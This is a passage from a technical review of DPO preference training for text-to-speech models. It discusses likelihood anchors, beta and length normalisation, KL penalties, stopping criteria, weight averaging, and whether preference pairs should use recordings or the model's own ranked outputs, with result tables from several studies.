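Without the anchor, the DPO loss approached zero late in training while the cross-entropy rose to about 10. If that figure is in nats per token, as is usual, the model predicted worse than a uniform guess over its 8,192 codes, which would give 9.0. The damage was severe and growing, but the 15,000-step checkpoint still got most characters right, so Xia and colleagues' conclusion that the model had lost its ability to synthesise speech is too strong for that checkpoint.

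Xia and colleagues gave the anchor a small weight, multiplying the DPO loss by 10 and the cross-entropy by 1, which is like a $\lambda$ of 0.1 on a per-token average. An anchor this weak would do little at first, but the preference loss shrinks as the margin grows, so the anchor has more influence later, which would explain why it was enough. The paper doesn't make clear whether the cross-entropy used the chosen readings or the corpus recordings, so we can't tell from this result which is the better anchor.

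The cross-entropy term also didn't keep every measure from getting worse. When Xia and colleagues kept the term and chose preference pairs by speaker similarity, similarity rose from 0.548 to 0.576, but the character error rate worsened from 4.72 to 5.50 per cent. Choosing pairs by prosody raised the error rate to 4.86 per cent. Their full method, which drew pairs from all three criteria, lowered it to 3.90 per cent.

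In *Bridging Data, Reasoning, and Alignment*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the same two options in a TTS model that takes in a conversation, writes out how the next line should sound, and then speaks it. They sampled ten responses per prompt, removed the unintelligible ones, and had Gemini 3.1 pick a winner through pairwise comparisons. They discarded winners whose voice didn't match the target and used the rest as the chosen responses in about 9,000 pairs. The anchor was the negative log-likelihood of these chosen responses.

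The test set had 500 dialogues in Chinese and English. Gemini and the human listeners rated the output from 1 to 5.

| Measure | What it covers | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER (%) | Word errors | 3.03 | 2.98 | 2.71 |
| SIM | Match to the target voice | 0.362 | 0.378 | 0.373 |
| UTMOS | Estimated quality | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.05 |
| C2I (Gemini) | Whether the written reasoning fits the dialogue | 2.87 | 2.88 | 2.90 |
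| I2T (Gemini) | Whether the speech follows the reasoning | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.61 |
| Overall (Gemini) | Consistency from dialogue to speech | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| N-MOS (listeners) | Naturalness | 3.22 ± 0.28 | 3.21 ± 0.24 | 3.25 ± 0.19 |
| S-MOS (listeners) | Speaker similarity | 2.19 ± 0.16 | 2.15 ± 0.23 | 2.08 ± 0.18 |
| C2I-SC (listeners) | Whether the reasoning fits the dialogue | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.02 ± 0.16 | 2.14 ± 0.21 |
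| I2T-MOS (listeners) | Whether the speech follows the reasoning | 3.15 ± 0.14 | 3.22 ± 0.07 | 3.30 ± 0.20 |

The paper doesn't define N-MOS and S-MOS, so the table gives their conventional meanings. The most noticeable gain from the added likelihood term is a lower WER. In the listening tests, the ranges for the two DPO versions overlap on all four measures, and their means differ by at most 0.12. The ranges are standard deviations, not confidence intervals, so the overlap doesn't rule out a real difference.

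In Hu and colleagues' table, plain DPO was slightly better than the starting model on both WER and UTMOS, and the anchor lowered both the automatic and the human scores for speaker similarity. These results contradict their text, which says that plain DPO slightly degraded WER and UTMOS and that the anchor improved every metric. Plain DPO didn't collapse, and they report no likelihoods, so the experiment suggests at most that an anchor can slightly improve accuracy in a run that wouldn't have collapsed without it.

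*AlignDPO* adds a different kind of term for chosen samples. Instead of raising the likelihood of their tokens, it trains three attention heads to move through the text from left to right:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}}(y^+),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}}=-\frac1L\log\sum_{\text{paths}}\prod_{t=1}^{T}A_{t,\,\mathrm{path}(t)}$$

$A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight from speech token $t$ to text position $j$, $T$ is the number of speech tokens, and $L$ is the number of text positions. The sum covers every path that goes through the text positions in order, and an extra blank position lets a path skip a speech token. With two speech tokens and two text positions, there is only one such path. If the attention weights along it are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is $-\tfrac12\log 0.72$, or 0.16. If both weights are 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

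With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the term cut WER from 7.0 per cent under DPO to 5.2 per cent on 706 English sentences. The share of utterances with at least four wrong content words fell from 1.42 to 0.57 per cent. On a harder set of 500 long utterances full of tongue twisters, postcodes and phone numbers, the term lowered WER only when restricted to chosen samples. WER was 29.7 per cent under DPO alone, 27.0 per cent with the restricted term, and 30.2 per cent when the term also applied to rejected samples.

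We can't tell from these results whether the alignment term prevents collapse, because DPO alone also improved the model. A model can also attend to the right word and still give the right speech token a low probability, so improving attention alignment wouldn't guarantee high token likelihoods.

### Models with continuous outputs

Diffusion and flow-matching models generate continuous values, so they have no token probabilities to sum. Developers train them by mixing encoded speech with random noise and having the model predict the direction from the speech to the noise. A low squared prediction error, called the denoising error, takes the place of a high likelihood. The margin becomes the rise in error on the rejected sample minus the rise on the chosen one, both relative to the reference model. If the error goes from 1.0 to 1.5 on the chosen sample and from 1.0 to 3.0 on the rejected one,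 the margin is 1.5, and the preference loss has improved even though the model now predicts both samples less accurately. The natural term to add is the original denoising loss on good speech.

*EmpDPO* reports that without the added likelihood term, the denoising errors on both the chosen and the rejected samples exploded after about 2,000 steps, and the final model couldn't produce intelligible speech. The paper gives no error rates for this run, so we can't tell how quickly the speech deteriorated.

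The team then added "replay", which applies the original denoising loss to extra clips, and gave it ten times the weight of the preference loss. Each of the 10,000 steps used 32 preference pairs and 64 replay clips. They compared replaying real recordings from the supervised stage with replaying the chosen samples, which the model had generated.

| Model | Emphasis gain | Character error rate | Loudness (LUFS) | UTMOS | NISQA |
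|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.069 | 0.7% | −19.7 | 3.58 | 4.42 |
| 10,000 more supervised steps, no DPO | 0.069 | 0.5% | −19.7 | 3.56 | 4.41 |
| DPO, replaying chosen samples | 0.136 | 0.6% | −14.0 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| DPO, replaying recordings | 0.136 | 0.8% | −19.6 | 3.55 | 4.34 |

Emphasis gain is the rise in an emphasis detector's score when the input marks a word for stress. With either anchor, DPO doubled the gain and the speech stayed intelligible. But the anchor that replayed chosen samples made the speech 5.7 decibels louder and lowered its NISQA score by almost 0.7. The UTMOS score didn't reflect the problem. The listening test used the version anchored on recordings. Its 364 participants rated emphasis at 3.56, up from 3.15 before DPO, while naturalness hardly changed (3.47 against 3.52).

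A second paper led by Jingbin Hu found much less need for an anchor. In *Preference Optimization with LALM Feedback for Continuous Autoregressive Non-Verbal Vocalization Generation*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce laughs, sighs and similar sounds on request. An audio-language model scored ten outputs for each of 5,000 prompts, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. The team tested its anchored loss, Anchored Flow-DPO, on 1,600 utterances scored by another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

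| Training | Final score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.96 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen samples | 75.00 |
| Preference loss alone | 75.43 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference loss | 75.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference loss with anchor | 75.80 |

The anchor added 0.11 points, with a small gain in English and almost no change in Chinese. The paper attributes the lack of drift to the anchor, but reports no denoising errors to show that drift occurs without it. Gentler training may explain the stability, since the learning rate was a twentieth of *EmpDPO*'s and training lasted about 940 updates (three passes through 5,000 pairs, with 16 pairs per update), fewer than half the number after which *EmpDPO*'s errors rose sharply.

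The original training loss can also stabilise reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025) rewarded a diffusion model for high UTMOS scores. Their method, DLPO, subtracts the denoising loss from that reward.

| Training | UTMOS | NISQA | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5% |
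| Reward alone (DDPO) | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1% |
| Denoising loss alone | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4% |
| Reward and denoising loss (DLPO) | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2% |

Combining the reward with the original loss worked better than using either alone. With the reward alone, even the UTMOS score it was meant to raise got worse. The result supports keeping the original loss in general, but it doesn't test likelihood displacement because this method has no chosen and rejected responses.

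### What the anchor costs

One objection is that the supervised and preference gradients conflict. With an anchor on the chosen response, some conflict is unavoidable if the anchor is to stop that response's likelihood from falling. The anchor pushes along $g^+$ and DPO along $g^+-g^-$. Their inner product, $\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$, is negative exactly when DPO alone would lower the chosen likelihood. In those pairs, the anchor raises the rejected response's likelihood more than the chosen one's, so the margin grows more slowly.

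Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025), in *LOOKALIKE*, argue that alternating the two losses is better than adding them. They trained a text model to write plausible wrong answers to maths questions and to describe the mistake behind each one. The figures below are the percentages of answers and descriptions that matched what teachers had written, with GPT-4o-mini judging the descriptions.

| Training | Wrong answers | Mistake descriptions |
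|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 47.68 | 53.96 |
| DPO-Positive | 47.80 | 52.74 |
| DPO and supervised loss added together | 49.14 | 52.44 |
| Alternating by epoch | 51.44 | 57.02 |

All these runs used pairs built from the teachers' answers. Alternating also did better on both tasks when the model generated the pairs itself. Parikh and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicting gradients but don't measure them. Alternating also gives the supervised loss full weight in its own epochs, while the combined loss scales it down, so the stronger supervised signal might explain the improvement. None of the speech studies compares alternating with the combined loss.

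A more serious objection is that the model learns everything about the speech used in the anchor, including its flaws. *EmpDPO*'s loudness problem is the clearest example. The chosen samples were the most strongly emphasised outputs, and many may also have been loud. Both runs used the same DPO pairs, but only the run anchored on recordings also trained on speech at normal volume. Recordings can pass on flaws too, such as noise or a monotonous reading style, so the anchor data need to be checked for faults that the pair selection ignored.

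The third objection is that a large $\lambda$ turns preference training into ordinary fine-tuning. When the anchor uses the total log-likelihood, a $\lambda$ of 1 is already large. With beta at 0.1, the preference loss starts with a weight of 0.05, so the anchor is twenty times as strong and the rejected response has little influence. The anchored runs still differed from ordinary fine-tuning. In *EmpDPO*, ten thousand extra supervised steps added no emphasis, while DPO with replay doubled the gain. In the experiment with laughs and sighs, fine-tuning on chosen samples gained 1.04 points over the starting model, and the preference loss alone gained 1.47.

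These studies don't report speech results across a range of likelihood-anchor weights, so they provide no basis for recommending a value of $\lambda$. *AlignDPO* varied the weight of its alignment term from 0.05 to 1.0 and found the fewest utterances with word-level faults at 0.1 to 0.3. A developer can run a similar sweep for a likelihood anchor and compare the results with those of a model fine-tuned only on the anchor speech, to check whether the preference pairs add any improvement.

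## How far should the model be allowed to move, and when should training stop?

In DPO, beta and the reference model determine how large a pair's margin must grow before the pair loses most of its effect on training. They don't cap how far the speech model moves, and it can drift a long way before the margin gets that large. An explicit penalty on distance from the starting model limits drift more firmly, but distance is a poor measure of speech quality. Evaluating newly generated speech is a better way to decide when to stop training, although few of the speech experiments compare stopping points directly.

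### What the reference model restrains

Rearranging the DPO loss separates the reference model's contribution from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}-m_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]\right),\qquad m_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

For each pair, $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a constant that sets the zero point of the margin. Suppose the reference model favours the chosen reading by 30 nats. With beta at 0.1, the loss would start at 0.049 without the reference term, and the pair would hardly affect training. Subtracting the 30 nats raises the starting loss to 0.693. To reach a margin of 46 nats, the model must favour the chosen reading by 76 nats. If the reference model had favoured the rejected reading by 30 nats, the model would need to favour the chosen reading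 by only 16.

The reference model does nothing else in the loss, so it doesn't resist a fall shared by both readings.

Speech datasets usually contain each pair once, in one order, so the DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. If the data showed a reading winning 99 per cent of its comparisons, the loss would be lowest at a finite margin. DPO comes from a reinforcement learning problem with an explicit penalty on drift, which covers every output the model might produce. The DPO loss is equivalent to that problem only if the data cover all those outputs and record how often each one beats another.

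### The arithmetic of beta

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which reaches 99 per cent when $\beta\Delta = \log 99 \approx 4.6$. The margin $\Delta$ must therefore be 46 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 460 nats when $\beta$ is 0.01. If both readings have 250 tokens, their average changes in log-probability differ by 0.18 nats per token in the first case and 1.84 in the second. Relative to the typical rejected token, the typical chosen token becomes 1.2 times as probable in the first case and 6.3 times as probable in the second.

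When the preference for a pair's chosen response reaches 99 per cent, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to a fiftieth of its starting value, but training can go well past that point. In the DPO runs by Vu and colleagues that used recordings, the probe gaps were 1.1 and 18.8 nats per token, about six and ten times what a 99 per cent preference requires for 250 tokens.

The optimiser may explain part of the overshoot. Vu and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. When the preference gradients shrink, Adam scales them back up, so the parameters may keep changing at nearly the same rate. For the same reason, cutting beta by a factor of ten makes the initial gradient ten times smaller but may hardly shrink the updates. Nobody has tested this explanation on the collapsed runs.

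### Long and short utterances

Because DPO sums log-likelihoods over the whole sequence, the same beta allows very different changes per token in long and short readings. The table shows the gap per token between two readings of equal length at which the modelled preference reaches 99 per cent, assuming 25 tokens a second.

| Length | Tokens | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 50 | 0.92 | 9.19 |
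| 10 seconds | 250 | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| 30 seconds | 750 | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Short readings therefore keep their influence until their token likelihoods have changed much more than those of long readings. The difficult texts in *AlignDPO* range from 3 to 139 words, so if the speaking rate is constant, a pair made from the shortest text has to reach a per-token gap 46 times as large as a pair made from the longest.

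Length normalisation removes this dependence by dividing each response's log-ratio by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Beta has to be much larger when it multiplies an average over frames instead of a sum. Pavlov and colleagues averaged over frames in GEPARD and set beta to 2.0, so a 99 per cent preference needs a gap of 2.3 nats per frame, or about 0.07 nats for each of a frame's 32 codes. For two one-second readings (21.5 frames each), this setting is equivalent to a beta of 0.09 in ordinary DPO, and for two ten-second readings it is equivalent to 0.009. At these lengths, a beta of 2.0 with averaging is no stricter than 0.1 with summing, so beta values can't be compared without knowing which formula was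 used.

Normalisation also changes how hard the loss pushes on each token when the chosen and rejected readings differ in length. If the chosen reading has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 500, each chosen token gets ten times the push of each rejected token. This helps to protect good speech from the downward push of a rejected reading that runs on too long. The reverse happens when the rejected reading stops too early. If it has 20 tokens and the chosen one has 100, each rejected token gets five times the push of each chosen token, including any good early tokens.

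The evidence that normalisation helps comes mainly from text. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open text models, compared ordinary DPO, a length-normalised version and SimPO, a related loss without a reference model. The normalised version performed best overall, and the final recipe used a beta of 5 for one epoch. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that the normalised loss was less sensitive to its settings than ordinary DPO and cut the average answer length by 15.9 per cent. Shorter answers are often welcome in text, but this result doesn't carry over directly to TTS, where the model has to read every word. Pavlov and colleagues report no GEPARD run without normalisation, so how much it contributed to their success is unknown. Normalisation also can't prevent displacement, because the loss still rewards only the gap between preferred and rejected outputs.

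### An explicit penalty on distance

An explicit KL penalty compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the reference model's at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\kappa D,\qquad D=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty and $T$ is the number of positions. Unlike the DPO loss, $D$ covers tokens that appear in neither response. In the earlier three-token example, training raised the probability of such a token from 0.10 to 0.67, while the DPO loss fell by only 0.01. The KL divergence for that change is 0.94 nats, so with $\kappa = 0.1$ the penalty would add 0.094 to the loss, far more than the 0.01 decrease.

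The penalty has no gradient at the start, when the two models are identical, so it doesn't restrain the first steps. It also limits drift only in the contexts where the training code computes it. Pavlov and colleagues attribute GEPARD's drift on unfamiliar material to a similar gap in coverage. The reference model in their DPO loss constrained drift only on the kinds of text in the preference pairs, so they broadened the range of texts.

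Some speech recipes omit the KL penalty. NVIDIA generally recommends GRPO over DPO, and its default GRPO settings leave the penalty off and rely partly on a very low learning rate. Developers who turn the penalty on also have to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. With dropout, two identical models can give different probabilities, and NVIDIA warns that the penalty becomes unstable.

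### Distance and word errors in CosyVoice

Vu and colleagues measured $D$ for CosyVoice trained with Qwen3-TTS speech and a beta of 0.1. They used the same fixed probes as for the likelihoods (Qwen3-TTS readings and CosyVoice's own earlier readings) and measured WER on the same 1,000 texts.

The table includes their staged method. In stage 1, each chosen response starts with the first 80 per cent of the tokens from a Qwen3-TTS reading, and CosyVoice generates the rest. Stage 2 uses complete Qwen3-TTS readings as the chosen responses and new rejected readings from the partly trained model. Direct training uses complete Qwen3-TTS readings as the chosen responses throughout.

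| Loss | Version | KL, Qwen3-TTS readings | KL, own earlier readings | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Before training | 0 | 0 | 3.91% |
| DPO | Stage 1 | 0.204 | 0.308 | 3.19% |
| | Stage 2 | 0.265 | 0.453 | 4.23% |
| | Direct | 0.391 | 0.640 | 3.30% |
| WPO | Stage 1 | 0.159 | 0.229 | 3.31% |
| | Stage 2 | 0.226 | 0.354 | 4.33% |
| | Direct | 0.345 | 0.509 | 3.25% |
| APO-zero | Stage 1 | 0.088 | 0.165 | 3.39% |
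| | Stage 2 | 0.113 | 0.331 | 3.38% |
| | Direct | 0.120 | 0.299 | 3.31% |
| NCA | Stage 1 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 3.48% |
| | Stage 2 | 0.016 | 0.098 | 3.49% |
| | Direct | 0.018 | 0.099 | 3.65% |

The two direct runs with DPO and WPO moved furthest from the starting model, yet their WERs are among the lowest. The stage 2 versions with the same losses stayed closer to the starting model but made more errors than it did. Any limit on KL that allowed the two direct runs would also have allowed the two stage 2 versions.

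A tight KL limit would still have been safe here, since all eight versions with a KL of 0.204 or less on the Qwen3-TTS readings made fewer errors than the starting model. But that threshold is known only in hindsight, and using it would have excluded two of the best results.

In the staged DPO and WPO runs, both KL and WER rose from stage 1 to stage 2. With APO-zero, KL on the model's own earlier readings doubled, but WER hardly changed. Stage 2 also changed the pairs and reset the optimiser, so the rise in WER can't be attributed to the larger KL alone.

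Vu and colleagues don't report $D$ for the collapsed runs. The fall in likelihood on CosyVoice's own earlier readings gives a rough estimate of the distance in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, because those readings are samples from the starting model. This KL gives more weight to tokens that training has made unlikely. For direct DPO with Qwen3-TTS speech, the estimate is 1.40 nats per token, compared with 0.64 for $D$. The runs at the smaller beta showed that this distance doesn't separate good runs from bad ones either.

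### Signals for stopping

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin. A pair can count as correct whether the chosen response's log-likelihood has risen by 5 nats or fallen by hundreds. In the collapsed DPO run, for a pair of 200-token readings with average changes, the chosen response would lose about 695 nats and the rejected one about 4,460, and the pair would still count as correct.

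The held-out preference loss is slightly more useful because it can show that a model is memorising its training pairs. *AlignDPO* used it for early stopping, and DPO cut WER from 14.2 to 7.0 per cent and raised speaker similarity from 0.601 to 0.617. This result shows that the stopping rule can work in a gentle run, but it doesn't show that the rule would catch a collapse, because the loss can't detect a fall in likelihood shared by both responses.

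The likelihood of the chosen responses can also mislead. In the first stage of Vu and colleagues' staged DPO run, it fell by 0.164 nats per token, but WER improved from 3.91 to 3.19 per cent. In the second stage, it fell by only 0.004, but WER rose to 4.23 per cent. Monitoring that likelihood alone would therefore have raised concern about the wrong stage. Of the measures they report, only WER clearly showed the problem in the second stage. Speaker similarity went from 0.721 to 0.723, and estimated quality on NISQA's scale went from 4.52 to 4.50.

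WER and duration have to be measured on suitable texts. After three rounds of DPO, GEPARD had no runaways on long texts in any voice but still often failed on single words.

The training target shouldn't be the only basis for deciding when to stop either. GEPARD's share of clean one-word outputs rose by 26.1 percentage points in the first round, 10.6 in the second and 3.6 in the third, so the target measure was still improving in the round that caused the drift on other kinds of text.

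The checkpoint with the lowest WER may also be lowest only by chance. Vu and colleagues' interval for 1,000 utterances was wide enough that differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. NVIDIA's DPO example holds out 256 pairs, which would give an interval about twice as wide if its utterances vary as much. When several checkpoints are too close to tell apart, the earliest is a sensible choice because it has had the least time to drift. The final WER should be measured on texts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

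### Published settings

| Recipe | Beta | Learning rate | Length of training | Choice of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlignDPO* | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Up to 10 epochs of about 2,400 updates | Held-out preference loss |
| NVIDIA, DPO | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Up to 10 epochs | Validation every 200 steps |
| NVIDIA, GRPO | KL term off | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Up to 20 epochs | Lowest validation character error rate |
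| Vu and colleagues | 0.1 or 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 epochs, about 35,000 updates | Fixed length |
| *EmpDPO* | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 updates | Fixed length |

Adam usually moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per update, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough upper limit on how far each parameter moves. If the rates stayed constant, that limit would be about 0.015 over all ten epochs of *AlignDPO*, 0.035 for Vu and colleagues, and 0.2 for *EmpDPO*. *EmpDPO* is also the one whose errors exploded without replay, but its model has continuous outputs and a different loss, so this only suggests that larger movement was the cause.

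NVIDIA's DPO example uses the same beta at which Vu and colleagues' model collapsed, but it uses a fifth of the learning rate and takes both the chosen and rejected readings in each pair from the model itself. NVIDIA's page gives no results for these settings. Still, these differences are a reason not to judge whether a beta is safe without knowing the rest of the training setup.

There is little controlled evidence on these choices. Vu and colleagues compared two values of beta at one learning rate. Xia and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training lengths. In their model, stopping plain DPO at 5,000 steps would have avoided the later damage but given up most of the available improvement, since the longer anchored run cut the character error rate about three times as much.

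### Averaging the weights afterwards

A developer can also reduce the movement after training by averaging the DPO model's parameters with those of earlier versions. StepFun did this in *Step-Audio-AQAA*. The supervised training had two stages, the second of which used selected data to stabilise the output format and strengthen abilities such as singing. StepFun started DPO from the first-stage model because the second stage had damaged some other abilities. It then combined all three models:

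$$W=\frac{5\,W_{\mathrm{SFT1}}+5\,W_{\mathrm{SFT2}}+W_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{11}$$

Since both later models started from the first, the same average can be written as

$$W=W_{\mathrm{SFT1}}+\tfrac{5}{11}\,(W_{\mathrm{SFT2}}-W_{\mathrm{SFT1}})+\tfrac{1}{11}\,(W_{\mathrm{DPO}}-W_{\mathrm{SFT1}})$$

The final model therefore keeps about 45 per cent of the parameter change from the second supervised stage and 9 per cent of the change from DPO. If likelihoods changed in proportion to the parameters, an 11-nat fall caused by DPO would shrink to 1 nat. Neural networks aren't linear, so the actual fall could be larger or smaller.

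StepFun's stated aim in merging the models was to combine their strengths and make answers more accurate and consistent, not to prevent acoustic collapse. Its ablations test the ratio and interleaving of text and audio tokens but not the merge, so there is no evidence that a 5:5:1 merge is better than any other mixture. StepFun had also excluded audio tokens from the DPO loss, which makes it even harder to credit the averaging with protecting the speech.

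Averaging takes little compute to test because it needs no further training. A developer can keep 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the change from DPO, generate speech from the same test texts with each mixture, and check whether any mixture keeps the benefits of preference training without degrading the speech.

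## Should the pairs come from recordings or from the model, and should they be regenerated?

It is safer to build the pairs from the model's own ranked outputs than from recordings. In several experiments, DPO badly damaged the model when the chosen response was always a recording. There is a good theoretical reason to regenerate the pairs as the model changes, but in practice some models improved over several rounds while others got worse in the second round.

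### Why recordings are too easy to prefer

A recording differs from generated speech in many ways unrelated to how well the speaker reads the sentence. It may contain room noise, a breath or an unusual pause. After tokenization, these differences appear as codes, or combinations of codes, that the model seldom produces.

DPO subtracts the reference model's log-likelihoods, so a recording's low likelihood at the start of training doesn't count towards the margin. The loss can still fall quickly if training can easily separate recordings from generated speech. Suppose one general adjustment lowers the log-likelihood of each token typical of generated speech by 0.2 nats relative to tokens typical of recordings. Over 250 tokens, the margin grows by 50 nats, and with beta at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007. The same adjustment works for every pair, whether or not the generated reading contains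 a mistake, so the model can lower the loss without learning to speak better.

If the model generates both readings and a ranking determines which is preferred, this adjustment barely increases the margin, because both readings contain the same codes about equally often. The margin can then grow only through differences that correlate with the ranking, such as skipped words.

The age of the rejected readings matters too. Averaged over random samples from a model, the gradient of that model's own log-likelihood is zero, because its probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are:

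$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

At the first step of DPO, all pairs have the same weight. If the rejected readings are random samples from the model, their pushes cancel on average, and the step amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Then the model changes while the stored readings stay the same. The average downward push on them becomes

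$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

As long as the pairs keep similar weights, old rejected readings keep pushing the model further from its starting point, but not toward any particular alternative. With fresh samples from the current model, the average push would be zero again.

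With ranked outputs, the chosen readings are also samples from the starting model, so the push to raise their likelihood largely cancels the push to lower that of the rejected readings, even when the pairs have not been regenerated. This reasoning applies only roughly in practice, because training recipes often exclude improbable tokens when sampling and reject the worst of several readings instead of a random one.

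### Recordings against ranked outputs

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed comparison in *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*. They wanted a TTS model to produce a laugh, cough or sigh wherever the text contains a tag for that sound. They fine-tuned CosyVoice2 on 573 hours of expressive Mandarin, then generated eight readings of each utterance in a subset of about 100 hours. Using a recogniser that transcribes both words and non-verbal sounds, they calculated a combined error rate for each reading and ranked the readings by it. They also used this error rate for evaluation, on separate test texts.

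| Chosen response | Rejected response | Error rate after DPO | With an added supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Worst of eight | 93.42% | 9.43% |
| Recording or best of eight, whichever had fewer errors | Worst of eight | 65.18% | 7.64% |
| Best of eight | Generated reading without the tagged sounds | 22.95% | 3.68% |
| Best of eight | Worst of eight | 2.59% | 3.03% |

Before preference training, the error rate was 3.47 per cent. Training with recordings as the chosen responses made the model's speech almost unintelligible. Even excluding laughs and coughs, the error rate for words was 93.20 per cent.

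In the second row, a recording became the chosen response only if the recogniser found fewer errors in it than in the best generated reading. The chosen recordings were therefore accurate by the measure that Li and colleagues wanted to improve, but DPO still badly degraded the model.

In the third row, both readings came from a model, but the error rate still rose more than sixfold. Li and colleagues explain that the starting model seldom omits the tagged sounds, so readings without them are weak negative examples. That might explain a lack of improvement, but not this much damage. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to be strongest when the rejected response is improbable, as it is here. The result suggests that recordings are one case of a broader problem, pairs whose two sides are too easy to tell apart.

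The supervised loss prevented most of the damage, but the model trained on recordings still made almost three times as many errors as before. Li and colleagues don't report likelihoods, so we can infer displacement from these results but not confirm it.

Two earlier TTS studies also found problems with using recordings. According to Vu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that ranked model outputs worked better than pairs with recordings as the chosen responses. Hussain and colleagues reported that Koel-TTS degenerated when the chosen responses were recordings and DPO used its default settings. But the damage isn't always severe, since direct training on recordings with beta at 0.1 raised CosyVoice's WER on LibriTTS by less than a point.

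A 2026 experiment extends the finding to speech restoration, which removes noise, echo and other damage from recordings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, generated several restored versions of each damaged clip. They paired two versions only if one beat the other on every measure of sound quality, content and speaker similarity. DPO on these pairs steadily improved the model, but the model collapsed when they always used the clean original as the chosen response.

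This test used AnyEnhance, a masked generative model, which fills in hidden codec tokens over several passes instead of producing them in order. With clean originals as the chosen responses, the share of pairs with a positive margin approached 100 per cent, and the margins grew so large that they were plotted in units of 100,000. The collapsing run scored better on the usual training measures than the healthy one.

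Zhang and colleagues believe that the model learned a shortcut, suppressing every output except the clean original. But suppressing everything else would make the original more likely, since probabilities add up to one. The paper doesn't plot the two likelihoods separately, and displacement would fit its curves equally well.

They also fine-tuned the same model on the clean originals without any rejected responses. Its scores improved slightly and then leveled off, but it didn't collapse. The clean recordings were therefore harmless as ordinary training examples, and the collapse came from always using them as the preferred responses in DPO.

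### Why SpeechAlign could still work

*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It used tokens from recordings as the chosen responses and generated tokens as the rejected ones, and reported that the model improved over several rounds.

One difference is that SpeechAlign regenerates the rejected responses each round, whereas Li and colleagues kept their pairs fixed, as did Zhang and colleagues. By the argument above, old samples push the model steadily away from its starting point, while the effects of fresh samples should largely cancel out, making training close to fine-tuning on recordings. SpeechAlign's samples still go out of date within each round, so short rounds should be safer than long ones.

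The quality of the starting model may also matter. If its speech is clearly worse than recordings, moving towards recordings in general will correct many faults, but a stronger model has less to gain. Tokenization left recordings with little advantage in word accuracy over CosyVoice's output, so training the model to prefer them taught it little about getting words right.

Both results can therefore be true, but no one has tested either explanation directly. That would require training one weak and one strong model on recordings, each with fixed and with regenerated rejected responses, for the same number of updates.

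### What ranked outputs can't teach

Ranking can only select from what the model already produces. If the model says a difficult name correctly 30 per cent of the time, at least one of eight readings will be right in 94 per cent of cases. If it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 34 per cent, and for most such texts the chosen reading would be the least bad of eight wrong ones. The best argument for using external speech is that it can supply an example the model would almost never generate.

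The model also improves mainly on what the ranking measures. Li and colleagues asked eleven volunteers to compare a model trained on ranked pairs with one given only supervised training, and collected five votes on each of 391 utterances. The preference-trained model won 340 votes and lost 273 on the accuracy of laughs and other sounds, with 1,342 ties. It won 674 and lost 683 on overall naturalness. The ranking had used transcription errors and UTMOS, neither of which measures whether a laugh sounds natural.

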